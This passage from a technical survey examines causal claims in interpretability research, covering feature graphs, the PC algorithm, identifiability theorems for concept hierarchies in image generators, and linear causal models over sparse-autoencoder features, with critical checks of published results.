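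Suppose features for "lung" and "oxygen" often occur in the same sentences. The co-occurrence graph joins them for that reason alone, whereas the mechanism graph adds an arrow only if some transcoder unit could carry a signal from one to the other and is active on the sentence. The arrow is more informative than co-occurrence, but still weak evidence of an effect. It points from layer 20 to layer 21 because the method allows no other direction. The score does not depend on how strongly the source is active, and the method sets negative values of $A$ and $G$ to zero, so a feature that suppresses another gets no arrow.

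Winnicki and colleagues call their scores linear proxies and say the next step is to add arrows based on attribution. Their main test asks whether the co-occurrence graph groups features by textbook chapter. It does, but the filtering had already used chapter information. This tests how well the graph follows the book's topics. Testing the arrows would require something different, such as ablating source features and measuring the effect on their targets. The automatic labels on the arrows are short phrases based on the sentences in which the features are active, so they may describe a relation in the textbook more than an operation in the network.

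Later sections cover methods that go further and infer the direction of arrows from feature statistics.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

Joshi and colleagues use a chatbot's refusals to show which claims each level of evidence supports.

| Evidence | Supported claim | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Observation:* an activation predicts whether the model will refuse. | One can read refusal from this layer. | This layer computes refusal. |
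| *Intervention:* replacing the activation changes how often the model refuses. | Changing this activation changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the only mechanism, or it will work against new attacks. |
| *Counterfactual:* for one harmful prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse. | The change would have caused refusal on that prompt. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

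A co-occurrence graph shows only which features were observed together. The arrows in a mechanism graph or an unchecked attribution graph are predictions about interventions, and they become evidence of effects only when someone edits the original model and finds the predicted change.

Joshi and colleagues place circuit discovery at the level of intervention. If changing a circuit changes the output, the circuit is *sufficient* to alter the behaviour, but other circuits might do the same. Whether the circuit was *necessary* for a given output is a counterfactual question. They recommend testing both. The agreement experiments tested both on average, sufficiency by keeping only the circuit and necessity by removing it.

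Counterfactuals should be easier to study in a network than in a patient, because researchers can rerun the same input with a single feature changed. The effect they measure still depends on what else they hold fixed. For example, if "Aunt" draws the model's attention to "Sally", ablating a feature for "Aunt" may have little effect when attention is frozen and a large effect when the model recomputes it. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, so Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state what they hold fixed.

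### Circuits and relations in the world

Even a perfectly traced circuit describes only how one network computes its output on the tested inputs. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for the final digits 6 and 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. If developers trained a model on a table of wrong sums, its features for 6 and 9 might instead activate a feature for sums ending in 4. The same interventions could confirm that causal link, even though the correct sum of $6+9$ is 15.

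The classifier for professors and nurses also shows that a cause inside a network need not be a cause in the world. Features for female-associated language pushed its answer towards "nurse", and ablation confirmed that it relied on such features. Being a woman does not make someone a nurse, but the classifier learned the link because the researchers had chosen training biographies in which every nurse was a woman. They later removed most of this link from the classifier.

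## A causal hierarchy of concepts in image generators

*Causal representation learning* goes further than circuit tracing and tries to recover the hidden factors behind a dataset and the causal relations among them. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025) presents it as a way to make generative models easier to interpret. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) combine it with sparse autoencoders. They prove that a hierarchy of visual concepts is identifiable under certain conditions, then train autoencoders at three denoising steps of an image generator and use a causal discovery algorithm to connect the features in a graph.

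The first version, from December 2025, treats image generators and language models alike. A revised version limits its main text to image generators and moves the language results to an appendix. Both versions rely on *causal minimality*, a preference for the simplest causal explanation that fits the data. For images, simplicity means few connections between concepts, and for text it means few distinct values for each concept.

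### Wholes as effects of their parts

In the usual hierarchy, arrows run from the general to the specific. "Bicycle" has one arrow to "wheels" and another to "frame", which implies that once we know a picture shows a bicycle, we can learn nothing more about the frame from the wheels. In real bicycles, though, large wheels need a large frame. We can repair the hierarchy by adding an arrow between the parts or by using separate concepts for large and small bicycles, but either change makes it more complicated.

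Kong and colleagues reverse the arrows, so that the whole is an effect of its parts:

$$\text{wheels}\rightarrow\text{bicycle}\leftarrow\text{frame}.$$

Suppose wheels and frames each come in two sizes, small and large, and someone pairs them at random. All four combinations are equally likely, so knowing the wheel size doesn't help predict the frame size. But only the two matching combinations make a usable bicycle. Among usable bicycles, you can tell the frame size from the wheel size, even though neither affects the other. The sizes are linked because we are looking only at cases with a certain common effect, here a usable bicycle, as with the flat battery and the empty tank. Statisticians call this selection, and a *selection model* uses it to explain why parts go together in natural images.

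One can still generate an image from the top down. Let $Z_1$ be the most abstract visual concepts, $Z_2$ the next level and so on, with the caption above them all and the image $X$ at the bottom. Each level is drawn from a distribution $p(z_{l+1}\mid z_l)$ that depends on the level above. In the example, one draws "bicycle" first and then matching wheels and frame. This is compatible with causal arrows that point upwards, because one can condition on an effect to get the probability of its cause, as a doctor does when inferring a disease from its symptoms.

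An effect is usually separate from its cause, as a barometer is from air pressure. But an eye is part of a face, so changing the eye changes the face by definition, just as replacing a wheel changes a bicycle. Even a correct arrow from "eye" to "face" would therefore describe what a face consists of, which is a weaker claim than most people would understand by a causal relation between two concepts.

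### The four conditions

The theorem for images concerns concepts with continuous values. Because arrows run from parts to wholes, the *parents* of a concept $Z$, written $\mathrm{Pa}(Z)$, are its parts, and its *children* are the wholes that contain it. The process that produced the images must satisfy four conditions:

- *Informativeness:* at every level, the concepts and some independent noise determine the image through a smooth function with a smooth inverse, $X=g_l(Z_l,\epsilon_l)$. The image therefore reveals the exact value of every concept.
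- *Smooth density:* the distribution $p(z_{l+1}\mid z_l)$ has no jumps or spikes.
- *Sufficient variability:* changing a whole changes the distribution of its parts in enough different ways.
- *Sparse connectivity:* for every part, there is a group of wholes that have only that part in common.

To state the variability condition exactly, take a whole $Z$ with $n$ parts, whose values are $\tilde z=(\tilde z_1,\dots,\tilde z_n)$, and define

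$$w(\tilde z,z)=\left(\frac{\partial\log p(\tilde z\mid z)}{\partial\tilde z_1},\dots,\frac{\partial\log p(\tilde z\mid z)}{\partial\tilde z_n}\right).$$

For any values of the parts, there must be $n+1$ values of the whole, $z^{(0)},\dots,z^{(n)}$, for which the $n$ differences $w(\tilde z,z^{(k)})-w(\tilde z,z^{(0)})$ are linearly independent.

For example, let $z$ be the size of a car, and suppose that the sizes of its wheels and doors are independent Gaussians with variance 1 and averages $m_1(z)$ and $m_2(z)$. Each entry of $w$ is $m_i(z)-\tilde z_i$, so the differences are the changes in the two averages. If the averages are $z$ and $2z$, every difference is a multiple of $(1,2)$, and the condition fails because wheels and doors always change in the same proportion. If the averages are $z$ and $z^2$, going from $z=0$ to 1 gives $(1,1)$ and going from 0 to 2 gives $(2,4)$, so the condition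 holds.

Sparse connectivity is where causal minimality enters. In symbols, every part $\tilde Z$ must have a set of children $\mathcal S$ such that

$$\bigcap_{Z\in\mathcal S}\mathrm{Pa}(Z)=\{\tilde Z\}.$$

If bicycles consist of wheels and a frame, and wheelbarrows of wheels and a tray, the two wholes have only wheels in common. In an example from Kong and colleagues, the condition fails because knights and horses always appear together. No group of wholes contains one without the other, so a model will learn a single fused concept. Pictures of horses without riders could separate the two concepts.

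The theorem also assumes *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it. For instance, two causal routes that cancel exactly would violate faithfulness.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that the true process satisfies all four conditions, that a learned model satisfies the first two, and that both give the same distribution of images. Suppose also that each learned whole has no more parts than the corresponding true one:

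$$n\big(\mathrm{Pa}(\hat Z)\big)\le n\big(\mathrm{Pa}(Z)\big).$$

The concepts are then component-wise identifiable at every level, so each learned unit carries exactly one true concept.

The proof starts with the captions. Let $u$ be the value of one caption variable, $c$ the top-level concepts that it affects, and $v$ everything else that varies in the image, independently of $u$. Let $\hat c$ and $\hat v$ be the corresponding parts of the learned model. Now compare the probability density of the same image under two captions, $u$ and $u_0$. Taking the ratio cancels the density of $v$ and the factor for converting between the two sets of variables, which leaves

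$$\log\hat p(\hat c\mid u)-\log\hat p(\hat c\mid u_0)=\log p(c\mid u)-\log p(c\mid u_0).$$

The left-hand side does not depend on $\hat v$, so its derivative with respect to any $\hat v_j$ is zero. The same must hold for the right-hand side:

$$\sum_i\left[\frac{\partial\log p(c\mid u)}{\partial c_i}-\frac{\partial\log p(c\mid u_0)}{\partial c_i}\right]\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial\hat v_j}=0 .$$

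If $c$ contains $n$ concepts, the variability condition gives $n$ captions for which these equations are independent, so every $\partial c_i/\partial\hat v_j$ must be zero. The true concepts that the caption affects therefore depend only on $\hat c$. They may still be mixed with one another, so the argument so far identifies them only as a block.

Overlaps between blocks separate the concepts. Suppose "bicycle" in the caption affects two concepts, "wheelbarrow" also affects two, and together they affect three. They must share $2+2-3=1$ concept, "wheels", and the proof shows that a model can isolate it. If connectivity is sparse, repeated intersections leave each concept in its own block. The identified concepts are then used in place of the captions to identify the level below, and this step repeats down to the image.

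The theorem refers only to the overall distribution of images, but the first step of its proof requires the two models to agree for each caption. The proof finds the connections between neighbouring levels by counting shared concepts, so it does not use a separate causal discovery algorithm.

### The counterpart for text

The theorem for text borrows from *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (2024) by Lingjing Kong and others. In the theorem, each concept has a finite number of possible values. A whole must have fewer values than its parts have jointly, and each of its values must imply something different about the rest of the text. Only some combinations of parts can occur. Two further conditions rule out duplicate concepts and require the concepts to be split as finely as the data allow.

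This proof works upwards from the tokens. It uses conditional independence to find groups of tokens that belong to the same higher concept, then merges combinations that lead to the same distribution over the rest of the text. For example, "hello" and "hi" become one value of a concept such as "greeting" if the rest of a letter has the same distribution after either word, but they remain separate if letters that begin with "hi" are less formal.

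Kong and colleagues used Gemma Scope autoencoders on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They divided each text into three segments and took features from layer 18 for the first, layer 19 for the second and layer 20 for the last. They expected later segments to contain more abstract concepts, because a model that has processed more text can summarise it. In one of the graphs, a feature for pronouns and references to people in the middle segment has arrows to two features in the last, one for a humorous tone and one for the role of a dog. Because layer and position change together, the experiment cannot show which one makes the features more abstract. Kong and colleagues did not edit the features, so the evidence is limited to what activates them and which arrows the algorithm drew.

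### From denoising steps to binary lists

The main experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose step numbers measure noise. They run from about 1,000 for pure noise down to 0 for a finished picture, so step 899 comes early in generation and step 100 near the end. As noise increases, it hides fine detail before the general layout. Kong and colleagues therefore treat features at step 899 as high-level concepts, at step 500 as mid-level and at step 100 as low-level.

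They trained a separate TopK autoencoder at each of the three steps, with 5,120 features and $K=10$. To prepare the data for causal discovery, they generated images from 10,000 captions in LAION-COCO, a collection of machine-written captions for web images. For each image and step, they listed the $K$ features with the highest average values. They converted each list into a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every feature on the list, regardless of its strength.

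The sampling program adds fresh noise between steps, so the features at one step do not fully determine those at the next. This suits causal discovery, which can fail when one variable is an exact function of others.

### The PC algorithm with three variables

Kong and colleagues ran the PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, on the binary rows. PC starts by joining every pair of variables with a line. It then removes the line between any two variables that are independent, either in the whole dataset or among cases that agree on some other variables. Finally, it turns some of the remaining lines into arrows.

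Take three features, "face", "eyes" and "mouth". Suppose the face feature is active in 20% of images. The eyes feature is active in 90% of those and in 10% of the others, and so is the mouth feature, independently of the eyes in each group. Over all images, the mouth feature is active 26% of the time, but among images with active eyes the figure is 65%. The two are therefore associated, and PC at first keeps the line between them. Among images with an active face feature, though, the mouth is active 90% of the time whether or not the eyes are, and in the other images it is active 10% of the time either way. PC removes the line between eyes and mouth, which leaves

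$$\text{eyes}-\text{face}-\text{mouth}.$$

Three causal graphs produce this pattern. The face may cause both the eyes and the mouth, or the influence may run from eyes through face to mouth, or from mouth through face to eyes. PC cannot distinguish these graphs, so it leaves the lines without arrowheads. It can rule out that the face is a common effect of eyes and mouth.

PC recognises a common effect by a different pattern. If eyes and mouth were independent over all images but became associated among images with the same value of "face", PC would draw

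$$\text{eyes}\rightarrow\text{face}\leftarrow\text{mouth}.$$

In larger graphs, arrows found this way can determine the direction of others. The conclusions assume faithfulness, that no unrecorded variable affects two recorded ones, and that the sample was not selected based on effects of the recorded variables.

### The cat-face graph

In the best example of the resulting graphs, feature 3556 at step 899 is active over the whole face of a cat. At step 500, feature 3044 covers the centre of the face. At step 100, feature 3066 is active on the eyes and feature 762 on the mouth. Steering the whole-face feature gave the cat a very different face. Steering feature 1026, also from step 500, changed only the upper part of the face.

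Feature 1026 also appears in the graph for a panda, where it covers one part of the animal, so the dictionary may reuse parts across animals. In another set of examples, steering "fire" or "mountain" changes different pictures in ways that fit the context, which suggests the same.

Kong and colleagues also tested on a larger scale whether noisier steps have more global features. For 1,000 images, they measured the share of each image where the strongest feature was active. Then they generated images from 10,000 captions, removed the strongest feature at one step, and compared the result with the original. The table gives the similarity between the two images, as measured with CLIP and with DINO, an image-recognition network.

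| Step | Area of strongest feature | LPIPS distance after removal | CLIP similarity | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 899 | 53% | 0.220 | 0.948 | 0.903 |
| 500 | 30% | 0.020 | 0.995 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 27% | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Removing the strongest feature early changed the picture much more than removing it late, which agrees with Tinaz and colleagues' finding that early edits control layout and late edits control fine texture. The area covered is weaker evidence for three distinct levels, since it barely differs between steps 500 and 100.

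Neither measure tests the causal links between individual features. A generator could determine the layout first and the details later without any particular face feature being linked to any particular eye feature. An early edit also passes through more denoising steps, so even an arbitrary change might grow into a large difference. Comparing each removal with a random change of the same size would show how much of the effect depends on the feature removed.

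### Changing the sparsity

Because the theorem depends on sparsity, Kong and colleagues trained two more autoencoders at step 500, with $K=4$ and $K=100$. They generated 100 pictures of pandas and measured how much the selected features' areas overlapped and how much of each picture they covered together.

| $K$ | Overlap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.108 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.089 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.235 | 37% |

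The middle setting, $K=10$, did best on both measures, although the difference in overlap between $K=4$ and $K=10$ is much smaller than the variation between pictures. The graph for $K=100$ had many connections that seemed irrelevant, while the graph for $K=4$ had too few connections to explain the picture.

This is useful for choosing $K$ but only weakly supports the theorem. If the lists given to PC grow with $K$, more features enter the graph, and it will become denser whatever the true structure is. The setting described as having no enforced sparsity still limits activity to 100 of 5,120 features, or 2%. A clear graph is easier to read, but the test has no independent record of the true concepts to check it against.

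### Editing at chosen steps

The hierarchy suggests at which step to make an edit. To change a drink and remove its ice, Kong and colleagues steered a cup feature at the high level while subtracting an ice-cube feature at the middle level. They did the same with a dog and its crown. In three other tasks, they compared their method with ordinary text-guided editing and with autoencoder features used without the hierarchy. The table shows the CLIP similarity between the edited pictures and the originals.

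| Edit | Text-guided model | Features without hierarchy | Features with hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a tabby pattern to a cat | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Add mountains | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Replace a rock with a textured stump | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Higher scores are better, according to the caption and the discussion, although an arrow in the published table indicates the opposite. The gain is clearest for mountains. For the stump, the differences are about as small as the reported variation. A method can also easily achieve similarity to the original by changing very little. On CLIP's measure of fit to the requested text, the hierarchical method only matched the better of the other two methods in all three tasks.

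The comparison supports choosing the right step for an edit, but it doesn't show that the graph's arrows help, because a user could choose the step by trial and error. Kong and colleagues argue that the graph shortens the search, since someone who wants to add texture to a stump only needs to look among the low-level features connected to "stump". They don't measure how much time this saves or how often the connected features include the wanted one.

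### Removing nudity and artistic styles

The largest experiment removes nudity from the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by subtracting a feature. It uses four sets of prompts: I2P, whose prompts tend to produce inappropriate images, and Ring-A-Bell, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, which are designed to get past safety measures. The table gives the failure rates of some of the methods as percentages, measured with a nudity detector. MACE changes the model's weights, TraSCE steers the sampling process, and a negative prompt specifies what to avoid.

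| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell (average) | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 17.8 | 88.10 | 98.70 | 69.70 |
| MACE | 1.51 | 0.70 | 2.82 | 1.51 |
| TraSCE | 0.45 | 1.75 | 3.97 | 0.70 |
| Negative prompt | 0.74 | 31.68 | 10.00 | 1.46 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.36 | 7.02 | 1.99 | 2.11 |
| Kong and colleagues | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 2.11 |

Kong and colleagues write that their method is best on every benchmark. In their own results, it is best on I2P and P4D, but MACE is better on the Ring-A-Bell average and eight methods are better on UnlearnDiffAtk.

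The UnlearnDiffAtk column may contain errors. For seven of the competing methods, including MACE, the figure matches the I2P figure to two decimal places. That is very unlikely for two different sets of prompts, so someone probably copied the numbers from one column to the other. The claim still fails without those seven methods, because TraSCE, the negative prompt and one setting of a method called SLD also have lower rates.

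The method remains among the strongest in the comparison and does little harm to ordinary pictures. On everyday captions, the score for how well pictures match their text stayed at 31.3. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from a set of real ones, rose only from 16.71 to 17.02.

Removing artistic styles involved more of a trade-off. The judge, GPT-4o, recognised Van Gogh's style in 95% of the unmodified model's pictures and in 30% of those made after the style was removed, the lowest rate among the methods compared. But its accuracy in recognising other styles fell from 95% to 88%, whereas three of the five competing methods kept it at 91% or more. When Kelly McKernan's style was removed, recognition of that style fell from 80% to 35%, and accuracy on other styles fell from 83% to 81%.

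Kong and colleagues also reduced nudity in images from FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX.1 that takes four denoising steps, by subtracting a single feature at three of them. The Ring-A-Bell average fell from 51.58% to 7.01%, and the P4D rate fell from 27.15% to 3.31%. The result shows that the feature controls nudity, but an edit made at almost every step can work without a hierarchy between steps.

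### Applying the theorem to autoencoder features

The theorem requires both the true process and the learned model to satisfy informativeness and smooth density. Autoencoder features fit these conditions poorly. TopK sets all but $K$ values to exactly zero, so each feature's distribution has a large spike at zero and is not smooth. The decoder is also not invertible on the full space of codes. For FLUX.1-schnell, it maps 12,288 feature values to 3,072 activation values, so many codes give the same activation. The dictionary-learning theorem can guarantee that the *sparse* codes are unique, but only under its own conditions and for a single level.

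The two kinds of sparsity also differ, because the theorem limits how many parts a whole is connected to, whereas TopK limits how many features are active at once. A "vehicle" feature might occur with three part features in any one image but with 50 across the dataset. A small $K$ allows this, but the theorem's limit might not. Kong and colleagues describe TopK as an approximation to the theorem's constraint, but they don't show how limiting the number of active features limits the number of connections.

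The three autoencoders together are also not the kind of model that the theorem compares. Each one learns to reconstruct activations at its own step, and nothing in its training relates its features to those at the other steps. One could instead treat the image generator as the learned model and use the autoencoders only to interpret it. The theorem would then apply only if the generator itself contained a hierarchy with few connections, and even then it would not show that the autoencoders find the right variables.

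Turning the features into ones and zeros widens the gap. The variability condition uses derivatives, which do not exist for binary variables. It also requires a whole with $n$ parts to take at least $n+1$ values. A binary feature has only two values, enough for one part, so a face feature could not separate eyes from mouth.

### PC and selection

PC conflicts with the selection model. PC identifies a common effect only if its causes are independent in the data as a whole. In a selection model, the data contain only parts that fit together, so the causes are already associated. In the bicycle example, a less strict rule that allows a few mismatched pairs would leave wheel size and frame size associated both before and after we account for the type of bicycle. PC would then connect all three variables but could not determine which way the arrows point. If the parts did become independent once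 the whole was known, as in the face example, PC would rule out the whole as their common effect.

Other methods allow for selection. In 1995 Spirtes, Christopher Meek and Thomas Richardson described causal discovery for data with both hidden variables and selection bias, work that Kong and colleagues cite. Such methods usually draw weaker conclusions than PC, but their assumptions are closer to the theory's.

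Hidden common causes are also a problem, because the variables given to PC don't include the prompt. The word "cat" may activate both a face feature and an eye feature, and PC may then connect them. The researchers know the prompts, so they could fairly easily reduce this problem by including them.

There may also be too little data for many of the tests. In a sample of 1,000 images with $K=10$, about 1,400 different features appeared on the lists. If that count is for one step and the features are about equally common, each appears in 0.7% of images. Two unrelated features would then be expected to occur together in only about 0.5 of every 10,000 images, so PC could not detect a negative association between them. It could detect strong positive associations, but a co-occurrence graph also shows those. Because each list has a fixed number of places, one feature can enter only if another is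 left out, which also creates negative associations between unrelated features. This effect is tiny for 1,400 equally common features but could matter among a few frequent ones.

The published procedure does not specify whether PC could draw arrows in either direction between steps or had to follow the order of generation. Under the selection model, arrows should run from eyes to face. In the generator, step 899 comes before step 100, so influence can only run from face to eyes. An arrow from eyes to face can therefore describe how pictures are composed, but not how the network computes them.

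### Steering one feature and measuring another

Kong and colleagues offer their steering experiments as evidence that the features are causal. The experiments show that the features affect the picture, but none of them changes one feature in the graph and records the value of a feature connected to it. Even when the researchers edit features at two levels, as in the new drink without ice, they change both features and examine only the picture.

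Steering a high-level feature does not confirm the selection model either. If a face is an effect of its eyes and mouth, then setting the face directly should not change them, just as pushing a barometer's needle does not change the air pressure. But steering the face feature in the generator does change the eyes, as one would expect if the generator determines the face first and fills in the eyes later.

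The theorem explains why sparsity should help, but it does not guarantee that every feature is valid. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly check the assumptions about the true process, which may not hold everywhere. They cite the clear graphs and successful edits as indirect support. They also cite work by Simon Buchholz and Bernhard Schölkopf (2024), which suggests that representations can still be useful when the assumptions are slightly violated.

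This reply is a reasonable defence of the features' usefulness, which the removal results support. It is less convincing as a defence of the guarantee of one concept per feature, because spikes at zero and binary lists are not small departures from smoothness. It does little to justify the causal arrows, because faces, eyes and mouths occur together in pictures of cats, and a graph of simple associations would probably look just as sensible.

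A direct test would be to ablate the cat-face feature at step 899, with the prompt and all random noise fixed, and record the features at steps 500 and 100. The comparison group should be features that are active equally often on cats but aren't connected to the cat-face feature in the graph. If the connected features change much more than the others, the graph has predicted an effect inside the generator. Testing the reverse arrow, from eyes to face, would require pictures with the eyes changed independently of the rest of the face.

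## Fitting graphs to features and training features with a graph

The PC algorithm produced the cat-face graph from ones and zeros. Other methods use the features' actual values and fit equations that predict each feature from the others. Some also build the relations into the autoencoder, so that the graph shapes the features during training.

### A linear model of 64 features

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) studied how features interact when a language model reads reasoning questions. They ran GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on three question sets: school science (ARC-Challenge), yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts (StrategyQA) and logical deduction (LogiQA). For each question, they averaged the activations at layer 12 of 24 over the tokens. For each set, they trained a TopK autoencoder on 300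 questions, then used the same 300 to fit and evaluate a graph. Each autoencoder had 256 features, with 13 active per question.

The graph joins the 64 features that were active most often. Let $C$ be a table with one row per question and one column per feature, and let $W_{ij}$ be the weight of the arrow from feature $i$ to feature $j$. The method minimises

$$\|C-CW\|_F^2+\lambda_1\|W\|_1+\lambda_2\big(\mathrm{tr}(e^{W\circ W})-64\big).$$

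The first term measures the error in predicting each feature from a weighted sum of the others. The second removes weak arrows. The third penalises loops. $W\circ W$ squares every weight, and the trace of the exponential adds up the products of these squares around every closed route. Two opposite arrows of weight 0.5 between the same features add about 0.06 to the penalty, while a single arrow adds nothing. The fitted graphs had between 226 and 260 arrows, about 6% of those possible.

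Ruling out loops limits each pair of features to one arrow but gives no evidence about its direction. Suppose two features have average squared values of 1 and 4, and their product averages 1. Predicting the second from the first lowers the squared error by $1^2/1=1$, while predicting the first from the second lowers it by only $1^2/4=0.25$. Ignoring the small penalty on weights, the fitted arrow therefore points from the first to the second. If we multiply the first feature's values by 3, the two reductions become 1 and 2.25, and the arrow reverses even though the causal relationship hasn't changed.

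### Scoring the graph with its own weights

To evaluate the graphs, Meherab and colleagues introduced the Causal Fidelity Score. For feature $i$, they set its values in $C$ to zero, recompute $CW$, and average the change over the features that $i$ points to. Call this average $\Delta_i$. They then pair 20 features that have many outgoing arrows with 20 random ones:

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{s=1}^{20}\min\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{central},s}}{\max(\Delta_{\text{random},s},\,0.001)},\;10\right).$$

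A score of 1 is meant to indicate no advantage over random choice. Features chosen from the graph scored 5.65 on average, compared with 2.48 for features ranked by activation, 3.38 for features ranked by variance and 1.03 for random features.

This "ablation" sets the feature to zero in the fitted linear model, not in GPT-2 itself. Suppose the graph has one arrow, with weight 0.8, from feature A to feature B. If A has the value 1, setting it to zero changes the prediction for B by 0.8. A feature C without outgoing arrows has an effect of 0. With 0.001 replacing that zero in the denominator, the ratio of A's effect to C's is $0.8/0.001=800$, which the cap reduces to 10. The ratio would be 10 even if removing A from GPT-2 changed nothing, so the score mostly confirms that features with outgoing arrows in $W$ have effects in $W$.

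The random baseline is also puzzling. If half of the features had no outgoing arrows, a quarter of random pairs would compare a feature that has arrows with one that has none. These pairs alone would usually contribute about 2.5 to the score. But the reported baseline is 1.032 on all three question sets, with the same standard deviation, even though the three graphs differ. Meherab and colleagues probably calculated it another way.

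They acknowledge that many ratios reach the cap because random features often have no outgoing arrows, and they therefore call the score a lower bound. The cap lowers the score, but comparing with features that have no effect raises it. If C had an effect of 0.4, the ratio would fall from 10 to 2. They suggest sampling only random features that have outgoing arrows. This would make the comparison fairer, but it would still not involve GPT-2.

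They also list as limitations that the model is linear, the features come from one layer of one network, and the competing methods are simplified versions. A classifier could identify the type of reasoning perfectly from the features, but they suspect it may have used the format of the prompts. Their chart of prompt lengths puts LogiQA near zero words, because that dataset stores the context in separate fields. If GPT-2 received only the text they counted, the LogiQA graph, which got the highest score of the three, has little to do with deduction.

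Two features at the same layer cannot affect each other during one forward pass, so rerunning GPT-2 could not confirm that the arrows represent effects inside the network. An experiment could still test whether features with many arrows affect GPT-2's answers more than features with fewer.

### Relations within and between tokens

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, fit a linear model that keeps the order of the tokens. If $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ in one layer and $z_t$ lists the concepts, they assume that

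$$h_t=Az_t,\qquad z_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{L}B_\tau z_{t-\tau}+Mz_t+\epsilon_t .$$

The matrices $B_\tau$ hold the arrows from concepts at earlier tokens, and $M$ holds the arrows between concepts at the same token. The arrows in $M$ cannot form loops.

Their theorem requires the noise terms in $\epsilon_t$ to be independent of one another and over time, with at most one Gaussian. The columns of $A$ must be linearly independent, so there can be no more concepts than dimensions. The matrix for the longest delay must be invertible, and the influence of past tokens must fade. Under these conditions, the activations determine the noise terms up to order and sign, but the concepts only up to an unknown invertible mixture.

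The mixture remains because we can remove an arrow between two concepts by redefining one of them. Suppose "appeal" raises "court" by 0.5 at the same token. If we replace "court" with a new concept, "court minus half of appeal", the arrow disappears and the model fits the activations exactly as well.

To separate the concepts, Song and colleagues add a condition on the pattern of arrows in $M$ and prefer models with few such arrows. But a preference for few arrows in $M$ alone would always select a model with no arrows between concepts at the same token, whatever the true $M$ is. According to the theorem, an alternative model may replace $I-M$ with $(I-M)S$ for any invertible $S$, and choosing $S=(I-M)^{-1}$ leaves no arrows in $M$.

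The delayed arrows can settle the matter. Suppose that, apart from the arrow between them, "court" and "appeal" each depend only on their own past. The new concept then needs an extra arrow from earlier values of "appeal" at every delay. Song and colleagues mention a version of their condition for delayed arrows and penalise both kinds of arrow in practice, so any guarantee has to come from both kinds together. The paper's September 2025 version relied instead on a more general theorem. The conference version replaces that argument because one of its assumptions cannot hold in a linear model.

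Training minimises the reconstruction error plus penalties on the absolute values of the noise terms and the arrow weights. The penalty on the noise corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a Gaussian. With Gaussian noise, the method would have the rotation problem described earlier.

The main advantage of a linear model is speed. Nonlinear methods of causal representation learning repeatedly calculate how each variable responds to every other. In Song and colleagues' tests, one such method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions and another could not go beyond 16. Their linear method handled synthetic data with up to 1,024 dimensions and reached a mean correlation coefficient of about 0.9. The data came from a linear model of the same form, so this is good evidence that the fitting procedure works when its assumptions hold.

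### Known phrases in real text

To test on real activations, Song and colleagues chose texts with predictable patterns, such as legal rulings, which often begin with "APPEALS" and end with "AFFIRMED". They looked for the strongest arrow between features that were active in such texts but not in others, then divided its weight by the standard deviation of all the weights. For comparison, they trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder and fitted a regression to its features.

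| Text | Song and colleagues | Ordinary autoencoder with regression |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 19.95 | 0.54 |
| XML | 8.63 | 0.94 |
| Email | 2.66 | 0.74 |

The score is higher when a matrix has few nonzero weights. If only one of 10,000 weights is nonzero, that weight scores about 100 whether it is 0.8 or 0.001. Their method penalises nonzero weights and an ordinary regression does not, so part of the large difference in score may come from the penalty rather than from finding the right relation.

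They also trained the method on activations from Pythia-160M over 50 million tokens, with delays of up to 20 tokens. The features scored about as well as those of ordinary autoencoders on standard measures. Many arrows look sensible. One runs from nationalities, such as "Japanese", to the nouns that follow them, with a weight of 0.81. Another joins "March" to full dates at the same token, but its weight is only 0.02.

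The examples come from a dictionary of 3,072 features, while the activations have 768 dimensions. The theorem requires the columns of $A$ to be independent, so it does not cover a dictionary with more features than dimensions. Song and colleagues also trained a version with 768 features, which meets that requirement.

Song and colleagues also used steering vectors to check whether the method recovers concepts, but they did not test the arrows by editing Pythia. As with the GPT-2 graph, the features all come from one layer. A change to that layer at one token can affect later tokens only in later layers, unless it changes which words the model writes. So when the text is fixed, an arrow from "appeals" to "affirmed" cannot represent an effect inside the network. It describes how the layer's activations follow each other in legal English, where both words may occur because the document is a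 court ruling.

### Dictionaries with parents and children

The graphs described so far do not change how general or specific the features are. Liu and colleagues' structured autoencoder allowed for patterns shared by many features, but without arrows. Hierarchical autoencoders represent the relation between a general *parent* feature and a more specific *child*.

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, start from earlier evidence that language models represent "corgi" as a sum of "dog" and a direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Their hierarchical autoencoder (H-SAE) has a main dictionary, and each of its features has a small dictionary of its own. The reconstruction is

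$$\hat h=\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\Big(z_j d_j+U_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j h)\Big).$$

The matrix $V_j$ projects the activation onto a few dimensions for parent $j$, the small autoencoder picks one child, and $U_j$ maps the result back. The small autoencoder runs only if its parent is among the $k$ strongest features, so a child can never be active without its parent. This also saves computation, because most of the small autoencoders are idle at any time.

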